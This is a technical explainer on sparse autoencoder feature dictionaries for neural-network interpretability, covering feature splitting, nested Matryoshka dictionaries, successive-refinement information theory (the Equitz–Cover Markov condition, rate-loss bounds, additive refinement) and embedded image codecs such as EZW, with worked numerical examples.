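# Can nested feature dictionaries for interpretability keep full fidelity at every level?

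## Sparse feature dictionaries and the problem of choosing their size

A sparse feature dictionary is a learned list of directions used to describe the internal activity of a neural network. It is a tool for interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. While processing a token (a word or part of a word), a model holds a vector of numbers at each layer, called an activation, which can have thousands of coordinates. A dictionary rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, each of which ideally stands for something a person can name. Dictionaries range from a few hundred entries to tens of millions, and their size changes what the entries mean. A nested dictionary contains dictionaries of several sizes, with each smaller one forming the first part of the next larger one.

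### Why researchers do not just read the neurons

In some layers, each coordinate of the activation is the output of one neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes these coordinates harder to interpret. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older image model has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

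The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) surveys the theory. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If a layer represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, and measuring one feature then also picks up some of the others. Superposition works because features are sparse. Nearly all of them are absent on any one token, so the few that are present rarely interfere with one another.

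Work from 2026 has somewhat weakened the case against using neurons as units of analysis. Arora and colleagues traced subject–verb agreement to small sets of ordinary neurons, as *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) recounts. These circuits were about as sparse and faithful as circuits made from dictionary entries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons from such a circuit that are quite easy to interpret, including one that fires before forms of the verb "be" in any language. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that many entries in one type of learned dictionary correspond to single neurons.

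All three concern the neurons inside a model's MLPs, the sublayers that process each token separately. Much of the work on nested dictionaries instead studies the residual stream, the running total to which every sublayer adds its output. The residual stream has no neurons. Researchers can examine its raw coordinates, but Shi and colleagues cite a benchmark in which dictionaries outperform both those coordinates and neurons at detecting named concepts and at yielding descriptions that predict when an entry fires.

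### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

The standard tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes in an activation and tries to return the same activation after squeezing it through a sparse code. Two equations describe it:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the activation, with n coordinates, and f is the code, with M entries, where M is usually much larger than n. Each entry of f is a latent. Each column of W_dec is an atom, a direction in activation space, and a latent's value sets how much of its atom goes into the reconstruction x̂. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) usefully distinguish "latents" from "features". The SAE learns latents, which may or may not capture features of the model.

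The function σ makes the code sparse. The SAEs of 2023 used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, together with an L1 penalty on the sum of the latent values during training. A later rule, TopK, keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK instead keeps the B × K largest values across a batch of B activations, so a complicated token can use more than K latents and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the code for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. Under all of these rules, training adjusts the two matrices and the biases to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂.

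A toy case with two coordinates shows the steps. Suppose three tokens in four are ordinary words with activation (0, 0), one in eight is a comma at (4, 3), and one in eight is a full stop at (4, −3). The first coordinate marks punctuation and the second tells the two marks apart. Give the SAE two atoms, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), use the same numbers as the rows of the encoder, and set the biases to zero. For a comma the encoder produces

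0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 and 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4.

TopK with K = 1 keeps the 5 and discards the 1.4, which arose only because the atoms overlap. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), which is exactly the input activation.

### Measuring size and error

The width of a dictionary, M, is its number of atoms. The active count, or L0, is the average number of non-zero latents per activation. In the toy case, the width is 2 and the active count is 0.25, since one latent fires on each punctuation mark and none fire on the words.

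The length of a description depends on the dictionary's width as well as the number of active latents, because a reader also has to know which latents fired. Naming k active items out of M takes on the order of k log₂(M/k) bits, so identifying 40 active latents takes roughly 230 bits at width 2,048 and 430 bits at width 65,536. Researchers often treat the active count alone as the description length, which ignores this difference.

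One of the two measures of error that recur in this literature is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error from guessing the average activation every time. A cruder toy dictionary with the single atom (1, 0) rebuilds both commas and full stops as (4, 0), a squared error of 9 on a quarter of the tokens, or 2.25 on average. Guessing the average activation, (1, 0), would give an error of 5.25, so the dictionary leaves 2.25/5.25 of the variance unexplained, or about 43 per cent. No other single atom can do better on this data. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report that an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, 40 of them active, explains 72 per cent of the variance at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which leaves 28 per cent unexplained.

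The other measure is the increase in the model's prediction loss (the cross-entropy on the next token) when the experimenter replaces the activation with its reconstruction and runs the rest of the model. The two measures can give different results. McDougall and colleagues found that unexplained variance was roughly equal at the three kinds of site where they trained SAEs, but the increase in loss was consistently larger in the residual stream than at the other two.

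Neither number measures whether the atoms are the right ones. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues that used 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and dictionaries with the same number of latents. Two common SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among the atoms.

### What happens as a dictionary grows

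A latent that fires on all punctuation in a small dictionary may be replaced by separate latents for commas and full stops in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues named this effect feature splitting. They trained SAEs on a one-layer model at widths from 512 to 131,072. In one example, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary, each with a narrower but still intelligible role.

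The toy case shows why training favours the split:

| Dictionary | Atoms | Latents active on a comma | Comma rebuilt as | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | (1, 0) | 1 | (4, 0) | 43% |
| General plus specific | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 2 | (4, 3) | 0% |
| Specific only | (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | (4, 3) | 0% |

The last two dictionaries are equally accurate, but the one that keeps a latent for punctuation in general needs two active latents where the other needs one. An L1 penalty ranks them the same way, with latent values summing to 7 for the general-plus-specific dictionary and 5 for the specific one. So the general latent disappears, although "punctuation" may well be a category the model uses. (Sometimes it survives with gaps in its coverage, a fault called absorption.)

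Nothing in the training objective stops this. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) extends the same reasoning to its limit. Whenever two atoms combine to fit one data point, a single atom pointing in that point's direction fits it equally well with a smaller L1 penalty. With unlimited width, one optimal dictionary has an atom for every data point, so it just copies the data and isn't useful.

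Splitting can also happen where there is no finer structure to find. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the data had two features by construction. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best two-latent dictionary. A researcher who sees a latent split therefore cannot assume that the model represents the same distinction.

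Larger dictionaries capture things that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues, as cited by Bussmann and colleagues, found that when they doubled a dictionary's width, about a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts, while the rest represented old concepts more sparsely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three separate SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The smallest has a latent for monuments and tourist attractions in general, including the Golden Gate Bridge, while the largest has one for the bridge itself. They do not say that one latent split from the other, but this difference in specificity is typical. The largest SAE also wasted more of its latents, with 65 per cent never firing on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with roughly 2 per cent in the smallest.

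In practice, people try several sizes and pick one. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation. The small ones gave broad, blurred latents and the large ones gave fragments and many dead latents, so the study uses 16. This is a sensible compromise for one project, but it discards anything useful in the other two dictionary sizes.

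### Why people want several sizes at once

Papers tend to give computing power as the first reason against training separate dictionaries of different sizes. Google's original Gemma Scope suite of 2024 had more than 400 SAEs and took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, according to figures collected by Shi and colleagues. For selected layers of its successor, McDougall and colleagues list residual-stream SAEs at four widths, each with three settings for the number of active features, so twelve dictionaries describe the same activations. Bussmann and colleagues call training such a range of SAEs the recommended practice but object to the amount of computation it requires.

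Nesting saves less than this suggests, at least in training. Compute grows with width times the number of training steps, as Templeton and colleagues note, so the largest dictionary in a sweep uses most of the compute. Bussmann and colleagues used a nested dictionary with levels (the sizes at which one can read it) of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Five separate SAEs of those widths, trained for equally many steps, would take about 1.8 times as much compute as the largest alone. The nested one took about 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE, so by this rough estimate nesting saves about a sixth.

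The better argument for nested dictionaries is that their levels share atoms. With separately trained dictionaries, someone who wants to know which finer latents correspond to a coarse one has to search for them. Bussmann and colleagues did this for a family of SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents, trained on a small model of children's stories. They matched latents across sizes by how similarly they fired, set a threshold for counting two as related, and kept only the closest coarse match for each fine latent. A nested dictionary keeps each coarse latent, with the same atom, when finer ones are added. A person overseeing a model could read the first 2,048 latents, form a view of what the model is doing, and examine the finer levels only where something deserves a closer look.

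The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains each level to reconstruct the activation without using the later ones. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use a version of this design, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes them as capturing concepts at several levels of detail in a single training run. Google still released them at separate widths, from about 16,000 to a million latents, and McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether Matryoshka training resolves feature splitting.

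### Two questions about nesting

A nested dictionary may not be able to match, at every level, a separate dictionary optimised for that size alone, when the two are compared at the same width and active count. In the toy case, the best single atom is (1, 0), the direction for punctuation, while the best pair, with one latent active at a time, is the comma atom and the full-stop atom. The best pair does not include the best single atom, so a nested dictionary that starts with that atom cannot grow into the best pair.

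The other question is whether the coarse levels hold the structure that governs the model's behaviour. In English, a capital letter follows a full stop but usually not a comma. Replacing (4, 3) or (4, −3) with (4, 0) preserves the information that the model has just read a punctuation mark, but removes, at that layer, the information it needs to predict whether a capital comes next. A coarse level could match the best separately trained dictionary of its size and still omit that distinction, because that dictionary omits it too.

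## Successive refinability: when a coarse description can be extended without waste

Engineers wanted nested codes for images and speech long before anyone trained a nested dictionary. Such a code sends a rough picture first, then extra bits that sharpen it. Ideally, the sharp picture takes no more bits in total than it would with a code designed to send it directly. This is possible at every length for some kinds of data and provably impossible for others. The theory measures length in bits and allows decoders far more flexible than a sum of atoms, so a positive result does not establish that nested dictionaries can do the same.

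### The shortest description at a given error

Take a source that produces independent samples of a random quantity X. An encoder turns a long block of samples into bits, and a decoder turns the bits into reconstructions X̂. The rate is the number of bits per sample, and the distortion is the average of some measure of error d(x, x̂), such as the squared difference. The rate-distortion function, R(D), is the lowest rate at which any code can keep the distortion to D or less. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that it solves a minimisation problem:

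$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing X̂ reduces the uncertainty about X. The minimum is over all random rules p(x̂|x) that turn a sample into a reconstruction with an average error of at most D.

The designer uses the best rule to build a codebook for blocks of n samples, rather than applying it to one sample at a time. The designer draws about 2^(nR) sequences of n reconstructions at random from the distribution of X̂ and gives the list to both encoder and decoder. The encoder then sends the index of a sequence close to the data. When n is large and R is just above R(D), the list almost always contains a close enough match.

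For a Gaussian (bell-curve) source with variance σ² and squared error, the formula has a simple solution:

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

Each extra bit per sample divides the error by four.

### Two stages and the Markov condition

In the two-stage problem, the encoder first sends a coarse message at rate R₁, from which a decoder reaches distortion D₁. It then sends an addendum at rate R₂ − R₁, for a total rate of R₂, and a decoder with both messages reaches a smaller distortion D₂. No scheme can bring R₁ below R(D₁) or R₂ below R(D₂). *Successive Refinement of Information* (Equitz and Cover, 1991) calls a source successively refinable if both limits can be met at once for every pair of distortions. A source need not have this property, because an encoder designed to use two bits per sample may not produce a good one-bit message as the first part of its description.

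Equitz and Cover proved exactly when it works. Let X₁ be a coarse reconstruction that achieves R(D₁) and X₂ a fine one that achieves R(D₂). Refinement from D₁ to D₂ costs nothing extra if and only if such X₁ and X₂ exist with X → X₂ → X₁ forming a Markov chain, which means that

$$p(x_1, x_2 \mid x) = p(x_2 \mid x)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2).$$

This condition means that once the fine reconstruction is known, the coarse one adds no information about the source. Equivalently, one can generate the coarse reconstruction using only the fine one and independent random noise.

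To see why the condition is necessary, consider what the fine decoder has received. Rimoldi (1994), in *Successive refinement of information*, worked out every pair of rates that a two-stage code can achieve, including for sources that are not refinable. The rates must satisfy R₁ ≥ I(X; X₁) and R₂ ≥ I(X; X₁, X₂) for some X₁ and X₂ that meet the distortion targets. The total splits into two parts:

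$$I(X; X_1, X_2) = I(X; X_2) + I(X; X_1 \mid X_2)$$

The term I(X; X₂) is at least R(D₂), because no reconstruction with error D₂ can carry less information. The other term is the information about the source that the coarse reconstruction contains and the fine one does not. If it is above zero, the coarse message includes bits that the fine reconstruction does not use but that still count toward the fine decoder's rate. Avoiding this waste requires the term to be zero, which happens exactly when the Markov chain holds.

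The condition is also sufficient, because it can be used to build a code. The designer draws 2^(nR₁) coarse sequences and then, for each one, a separate list of 2^(n(R₂−R₁)) fine sequences from the distribution of X₂ given X₁. The encoder finds a coarse sequence close to the data, sends its index, and searches only the fine sequences listed under it. The codebook is a tree with 2^(nR₂) leaves. Under the Markov condition, the tree's required rate is I(X; X₂), which equals R(D₂), so the tree is no larger than the best fine codebook built from scratch.

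Zhou and Motani (2023), in *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding*, credit Koshelev with proving that the condition is sufficient before Equitz and Cover did. In papers from 1978 onwards, he called the property divisibility. The result also extends to any number of stages. Zhou, Tian and Liu (2022) note in *Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* that if a Markov chain runs from the source through the finest reconstruction down to the coarsest, the total rate for the first k stages reduces to I(X; X_k), the same as for the kth reconstruction alone.

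Kostina and Tuncel (2017), in *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources*, interpret the Markov condition in terms of the decoder's remaining uncertainty. After the coarse message, the decoder has a probability distribution over the possible values of X, and the addendum has to describe a source with that distribution. The Markov condition ensures that the uncertainty left after both messages is the same as after the best single-stage fine code. Kostina and Tuncel also draw Rimoldi's result as a curve showing the lowest total rate for each coarse rate. For a source that is not refinable, the curve starts above R(D₂) and falls as the coarse rate increases. If both stages use the same measure of error, the curve must reach R(D₂), because the encoder can always send the whole fine description first. A designer can therefore choose which stage uses more rate than it needs.

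### The Gaussian source

Take a Gaussian source with variance 1 under squared error. An error of 1/4 costs ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit per sample, and an error of 1/16 costs ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. After the coarse stage, the residual X − X₁ is itself Gaussian with variance 1/4. Describing that residual to within 1/16 costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/16} = 1 \text{ bit},$$

which is exactly the missing bit.

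The Markov chain is easy to see when the sample is a sum of three independent Gaussian parts, X = X₁ + U + N, with variances 3/4, 3/16 and 1/16. The coarse reconstruction is X₁, which leaves an error of U + N with variance 1/4. The fine reconstruction is X₁ + U, which leaves an error of N with variance 1/16. Since N is independent of both X₁ and U, someone who already knows X₁ + U learns nothing more about X from X₁.

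Nesting even makes this source cheaper to encode. With blocks of 20 samples, a direct two-bit code has 2⁴⁰ codewords, so a plain search for the best match takes about a trillion comparisons. Equitz and Cover's two-stage code searches 2²⁰ coarse sequences and then 2²⁰ corrections, or about two million comparisons in all. (Blocks of 20 are too short to reach the theoretical limits, but the saving grows with the length of the block.)

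### Other sources that refine without loss

Equitz and Cover showed that every source with a finite set of symbols is refinable under Hamming distortion, which is 0 for the right symbol and 1 for any wrong one. For a fair coin, for example, a coarse description with an error rate of one quarter requires 0.19 bits per toss, and a fine one with an error rate of one eighth requires 0.46. Flipping the best fine reconstruction at random one time in six raises its error rate to exactly one quarter and gives it the same statistics as the best coarse code. The coarse reconstruction is therefore a noisier copy of the fine one, as the condition requires.

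With more symbols, the best code never outputs the rarest ones when the permitted error is high. As the permitted error shrinks, the code adds symbols and drops none, so the fine code uses at least as many symbols as the coarse one.

Their other example uses absolute error |x − x̂| and the Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Each halving of the error takes one more bit. Their proof implies that the correction from the coarse reconstruction to the fine one is partly sparse. It is exactly zero with probability (D₂/D₁)², so when the error halves, a quarter of the samples need no correction.

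Logarithmic loss is a measure for decoders that output a probability for every symbol instead of a single guess. If the decoder gives probability q(x) to the true symbol x, the loss is log 1/q(x), which has the same form as a language model's cross-entropy loss. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (No and Weissman, 2017) gives a very short proof that every source with finitely many symbols is refinable under this measure. The rate-distortion function is a straight line, R(D) = H(X) − D, where H(X) is the entropy, the number of bits per sample that an exact description needs. The encoder can reach any point on the line by sending some fraction of the samples exactly and nothing about the rest, for which the decoder uses the overall symbol frequencies. It refines the description by sending more of the samples.

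With four equally likely symbols, for example, the entropy is 2 bits. Describing half of the samples exactly reduces the average loss to 1 bit, and describing three quarters reduces it to half a bit. The finer description can extend the coarser one without waste, but the coarser one is a poor summary because it contains nothing about half of the data. A coarse description can therefore meet the rate-distortion limit without capturing any general structure.

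No and Weissman also prove that only the coarse stage has to use logarithmic loss, while the fine stage can use any measure of error. One can build the coarse description by erasing the best fine reconstruction on a random share of the samples, until what remains carries R₁ bits of information about X. A decoder that outputs the correct probabilities for X given what remains has an average loss of H(X) − R₁, the lowest possible at that rate. The coarse description is again a blurred copy of the fine one, so the Markov condition holds. The theory allows the two stages to use different measures, and *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (No, Ingber and Weissman, 2015) states the condition that way.

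### Where refinement fails

Equitz and Cover's counterexample has three symbols, 1, 2 and 3, and measures error as |x − x̂|. We can give the middle symbol probability 0.1 and the outer two 0.45 each, but their argument works for any middle probability below 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17).

The best fine code, with a target error of 0.40, never outputs a 2, because the source so seldom produces one. The best coarse code, with a target error of 0.84, outputs a 2 half of the time, because the encoder is sending almost no information at that error and a 2 is never off by more than 1.

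This breaks the Markov chain because the best coarse reconstruction cannot be a blurred copy of the best fine one. When the fine code outputs a 1 or a 3, the probability that the true symbol was 2 is 0.1. When the coarse code outputs a 2, that probability is 0.111, and when it outputs a 1 or a 3, it is 0.089. Blurring the fine output can only average distributions that each give symbol 2 a probability of 0.1, so the result is also 0.1 and cannot match either coarse value.

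A source can be successively refinable for one pair of errors but not for another. Equitz and Cover give an exact test for cases where both codes use all three symbols. By that test, the same coarse description at 0.84 extends without loss to any error below about 0.11, where the fine code uses the middle symbol again.

This counterexample proves that waste is sometimes unavoidable, but here it is at most the rate of the coarse description, which is only 0.017 bits per sample. In general, the loss at the fine stage never has to exceed the coarse rate, because an encoder can ignore the coarse description and start again from scratch.

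A source with two humps is a more relevant failure for sparse features. In *Failure of successive refinement for symmetric Gaussian mixtures*, Chow and Berger (1997) proved that an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −μ and μ and the same variance σ² is not successively refinable. No and colleagues cite this as a standard example of failure under squared error.

The reason is clearest when the fine error is exactly σ². The best fine reconstruction then identifies the hump that a sample came from and outputs its centre, −μ or μ, without describing the position within the hump. A coarser code has fewer bits, so it must sometimes choose the wrong hump. If the coarse reconstructions are −m and m, choosing the wrong one for a sample at x adds 4m|x| to the squared error, which is large for samples far from zero and small for those near it. The best coarse code therefore makes fewer mistakes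 on outlying samples, so its output depends on the position within the hump. The fine reconstruction does not contain that position, and blurring cannot recover it.

A formula that Kostina and Tuncel give for all optimal codes makes this exact. Under squared error, the probability of a sample at x given one coarse output, divided by its probability given another, must be a pure exponential in x, which grows without limit in one direction. If the coarse output depended only on the hump, each of these probabilities would be a weighted sum of the same two Gaussians. The ratio of two such sums cannot be a pure exponential unless each output identifies one hump with certainty, and that certainty would bring the coarse error down to the fine one.

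The argument does not require the humps to be equally likely. This matters because a sparse feature tends to produce a lopsided mixture, with most activations along its direction near zero and a few around some larger value. A Gaussian source can be refined without waste, but it is a poor model for such data, at least at levels so coarse that the code does not yet fully specify whether the feature is present.

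### How large the waste can be

The rate loss at a stage is the rate a staged code uses minus the best single-stage rate for the same distortion, so L₁ = R₁ − R(D₁) and L₂ = R₂ − R(D₂). Lastras and Berger (2001), in *All sources are nearly successively refinable*, proved that under squared error, every source of independent samples and every pair of distortions has a code that keeps both losses to at most half a bit per sample. Feng and Effros (2003), in *Improved bounds for the rate loss of multiresolution source codes*, tightened this bound and covered the cases in which one stage must have zero rate loss.

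| Requirement | Lastras and Berger | Feng and Effros |
|---|---|---|
| Share the loss between stages | at most 0.5 bit at each stage | below 0.3802 bit at each stage |
| No loss at the coarse stage | at most 1 bit at the fine stage | below 0.7250 bit at the fine stage |
| No loss at the fine stage | at most 0.5 bit at the coarse stage, with almost no fine loss, if the fine error is small enough | below 1.1610 bits at the coarse stage, for any fine error |

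The half-bit figure can be explained by replacing the best reconstruction at each level with the sample plus Gaussian noise. Y₂ is X plus noise of variance D₂, and Y₁ is Y₂ plus further noise that brings the total variance to D₁. Both meet their distortion targets, and X, Y₂ and Y₁ form a Markov chain for any source because Y₁ is made by adding noise to Y₂.

It remains to check how far noisy copies fall short of the best reconstruction. Let X̂ be the best reconstruction at distortion D and let Y be X plus independent noise of variance D. Then

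$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;\hat{X}) + I(X;Y \mid \hat{X}) \le R(D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{D}{D}\right) = R(D) + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

To someone who already knows X̂, Y adds only a noisy copy of the residual X − X̂, in which the residual and the noise each have power D. A signal with the same power as the noise can convey at most half a bit.

On the Gaussian source of variance 1, this crude scheme loses only 0.16 bits at error 1/4 and 0.04 bits at error 1/16, so the half-bit bound is often pessimistic. For a Gaussian source, half a bit corresponds to a factor of two in squared error. It is a modest addition to a description of six bits per sample, but for a description of a fifth of a bit the bound guarantees almost nothing, and sparse codes for activations use only a fraction of a bit per coordinate. "Nearly successively refinable" is a fair title for high-quality audio or images, where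 rates are comfortably above one bit, but it is too optimistic for very short descriptions.

### When the fine reconstruction has to add to the coarse one

All of these results leave the decoder free to combine the messages in any way. The fine decoder can treat the coarse message as an instruction to switch to a different codebook, and its output need not resemble the coarse reconstruction at all. Tuncel and Rose (2003), in *Additive Successive Refinement*, studied a more restricted decoder, which engineers often prefer for speech because it needs less memory. If i is the coarse message and j the addendum, the two outputs are

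$$\hat{X}_1 = g_1(i), \qquad \hat{X}_2 = g_1(i) + g_2(j).$$

The additive decoder is restricted because it looks up the correction g₂(j) without using i, so it must use the same table of corrections for every coarse reconstruction. Addition itself adds no restriction, since any fine reconstruction equals the coarse one plus the difference between them. With blocks of 20 samples and one bit per sample at each stage, the unrestricted decoder stores about a trillion fine sequences, whereas the additive one stores about a million coarse sequences and a million corrections.

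Tuncel and Rose found that an additive code for a refinable source avoids all loss if and only if the Markov condition holds and the correction U = X₂ − X₁ is independent of X₁. If some corrections are useful only after certain coarse outputs, a shared table wastes entries on combinations that never occur.

The Gaussian source passes this test because its coarse part and its correction are independent by construction. The Laplacian source also passes under absolute error. More generally, additive refinement incurs no rate loss for any continuous source at distortions low enough that the source can be written as a reconstruction plus independent noise of the ideal shape (Gaussian for squared error, Laplacian for absolute error). For the two-humped mixture, this means errors of σ² or less. Once a code identifies which hump a sample came from, it can refine the position additively without rate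 loss.

Tuncel and Rose's main counterexample is a source of zeros and ones under squared error, where the decoder may output any real number. This source is refinable at every pair of distortions but not additively refinable at any. Suppose the source is a fair coin, and the coarse message is right three times in four and the fine description seven times in eight. Under squared error the best output is the probability that the true value is 1, so the coarse decoder outputs 1/4 or 3/4 and the fine decoder 1/8 or 7/8. The corrections from 1/4 are −1/8 and +5/8, and those from 3/4 are +1/8 and −5/8. The two sets do not overlap, so a shared table of corrections cannot work for both without waste.

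In another example, with three symbols under Hamming distortion and addition modulo three, additive refinement is free only when the coarse error is so small that the coarse code already uses every symbol. (It is also free in the trivial case of a coarse message with no content.)

For additive codes in general, Feng and Effros give two bounds on the loss. One is useful mainly at low rates, and the other depends on the source's entropy.

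Dictionaries resemble the additive decoder more than the free one, because the atoms added at a finer level are the same whichever coarse latents are active. In the toy data with commas and full stops, suppose the coarse message marks each token as a word or a punctuation mark, which takes 0.81 bits per token, and the addendum distinguishes commas from full stops. A free decoder needs the addendum only on punctuation, which is one token in four, so the addendum takes 0.25 bits per token. The total is 1.06 bits, which is the entropy of the data, so the exact description contains no waste. An additive decoder must recover the whole pattern of corrections from the addendum alone, including the zeros on words. That pattern has an entropy of 1.06 bits per token, so the total rises to 1.87 bits.

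A dictionary falls somewhere between these two decoders. Its corrections come from a fixed set, but someone storing its latents could still save bits because the comma correction appears only on punctuation. The number of active latents doesn't reflect such savings, so a nested description of the toy data can require no extra bits and still need twice as many active latents on each comma as the best separate dictionary.

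### Long blocks and single samples

The theorem also assumes long blocks of independent samples, and without them even the Gaussian source is not successively refinable. Equitz and Cover consider an encoder that handles one Gaussian sample at a time. With one bit, the best it can do is send the sign, and the decoder outputs about 0.80 or −0.80. The squared error is 0.363, compared with 0.25 for long blocks at the same rate. The best two-bit code cuts the line at 0 and ±0.98, which splits each half in two and so refines the one-bit code. The best three-bit code cuts at 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. It has no cut at ±0.98, so it does not refine the two-bit code, and a designer who wants to use it has to know from the start that three bits will be available.

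Sparse autoencoders are in a similar position because they encode each activation separately. An activation has thousands of coordinates, but they are neither independent nor identically distributed, so the activation cannot simply substitute for a long block.

For a finite block of n samples, the best achievable rate exceeds R(D) by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. For a Gaussian source with n = 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of missing the target error, the excess is about 0.075 bits per sample. No and colleagues found that nesting does not increase this excess for Gaussian sources under squared error, or for discrete sources under Hamming distortion apart from a few exceptional error levels. Their result limits the chance of failure at each stage separately. Zhou and Motani discuss a single limit on the chance that either stage fails. Under that limit, even refinable sources face a trade-off,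 because a small excess at one stage requires a larger one at the other.

Merhav (2025), in *Successive Refinement for Lossy Compression of Individual Sequences*, drops the assumption that the data follow a probability distribution and considers one fixed sequence and encoders with a limited number of internal states. Mutual information requires probabilities, so Merhav instead measures a sequence's complexity by how much the Lempel–Ziv method, the basis of many file compressors, can shorten it. For a sufficiently long sequence, the coarse rate must be at least the complexity of the coarse reconstruction, up to a vanishing correction. The total rate must be at least that amount plus the complexity of the fine reconstruction for a decoder that already has the coarse one. These bounds have the same two-part structure as Rimoldi's, and a matching scheme approaches them, so this structure does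 not depend on independent samples. However, no counterpart to the Markov theorem identifies which sequences refine without loss.

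## Embedded codecs: how image, video and audio formats allow truncation at any point

An embedded code is a stream of bits that a decoder can stop reading at many points, with quality rising the further it reads. Embedded image codecs have worked well since the early 1990s, even though photographs do not follow the simple distributions of refinement theory and people often compress them to less than one bit per pixel, where the general guarantee of half a bit is little use. Scalable video has a larger overhead for allowing truncation, and the difference helps show what the image codecs depend on.

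### Concentrating an image in a few coefficients

Image codecs first rewrite the pixels as coefficients in another basis, often with a wavelet transform. The simplest wavelet replaces two neighbouring values with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Pixels of 100 and 102 become 142.8 and −1.4. The squares of each pair add up to 20,404, but the difference contributes only 2 of that. A codec applies similar filters along rows and columns, which gives a smaller, blurred copy of the image and three sets of detail coefficients. It then repeats the process several times, each time on the latest blurred copy. Smooth areas give detail coefficients close to zero, so a few coefficients hold most of the energy (the sum of squares).

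Since the transform preserves sums of squares, an error in one coefficient adds its own square to the squared error of the image. Said and Pearlman, in *A New Fast and Efficient Image Codec Based on Set Partitioning*, use this to decide what to send first. Sending the exact value of a coefficient c lowers the mean squared error by c²/N, where N is the number of pixels, so the largest coefficients should go first. In an orthogonal basis, the best k coefficients to keep are the k largest, and the best k + 1 include all of them.

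How fast the error falls depends on how quickly the coefficients shrink. If the kth largest coefficient is proportional to k^(−γ), keeping only the K largest leaves a squared error proportional to K^(1−2γ), and the number of bits is roughly proportional to K. In *Analysis of Low Bit Rate Image Transform Coding*, Mallat and Falzon (1998) found that γ is around 1 for most natural images at rates below one bit per pixel, so doubling the bits roughly halves the error. They conclude that a basis's performance at these rates depends mainly on whether it can approximate an image with a few non-zero coefficients. Sparse autoencoders are trained to do something very similar for activations.

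Embedded image coding does not require wavelets. In *Fast Progressive Image Coding without Wavelets*, Malvar (2000) built a fully embedded coder on a different fixed transform with overlapping blocks.

### Sending the most significant bits first

Shapiro (1993) introduced the embedded zerotree wavelet coder in *Embedded Image Coding Using Zerotrees of Wavelet Coefficients*. The coder sends even the largest coefficient as a rough value first and refines it later. Shapiro, Martucci and Czigler describe the procedure in *Compression of Multispectral Landsat Imagery Using the Embedded Zerotree Wavelet (EZW) Algorithm*. The encoder picks a threshold T that is more than half the size of the largest coefficient but no larger than it. A "dominant" pass identifies which coefficients reach T and gives their signs. A "subordinate" pass then sends one more bit for every coefficient found so far, indicating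 whether it lies in the upper or lower half of its current range. The encoder halves T and repeats both passes. At any point, the decoder uses the midpoint of each found coefficient's range and sets the rest to zero.

For example, an encoder might start at T = 32 with four coefficients: 53, −22, 9 and 3. The first pass finds only the 53. The decoder can now infer that this coefficient is between 32 and 64, so it sets the value to 48. The next bit narrows the range to between 48 and 64, and the decoder changes the value to 56.

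| Pass | Total bits | Decoder's values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing received | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3,383 |
| T = 32, dominant | 5 | 48, 0, 0, 0 | 599 |
| T = 32, subordinate | 6 | 56, 0, 0, 0 | 583 |
| T = 16, dominant | 10 | 56, −24, 0, 0 | 103 |
| T = 16, subordinate | 12 | 52, −20, 0, 0 | 95 |
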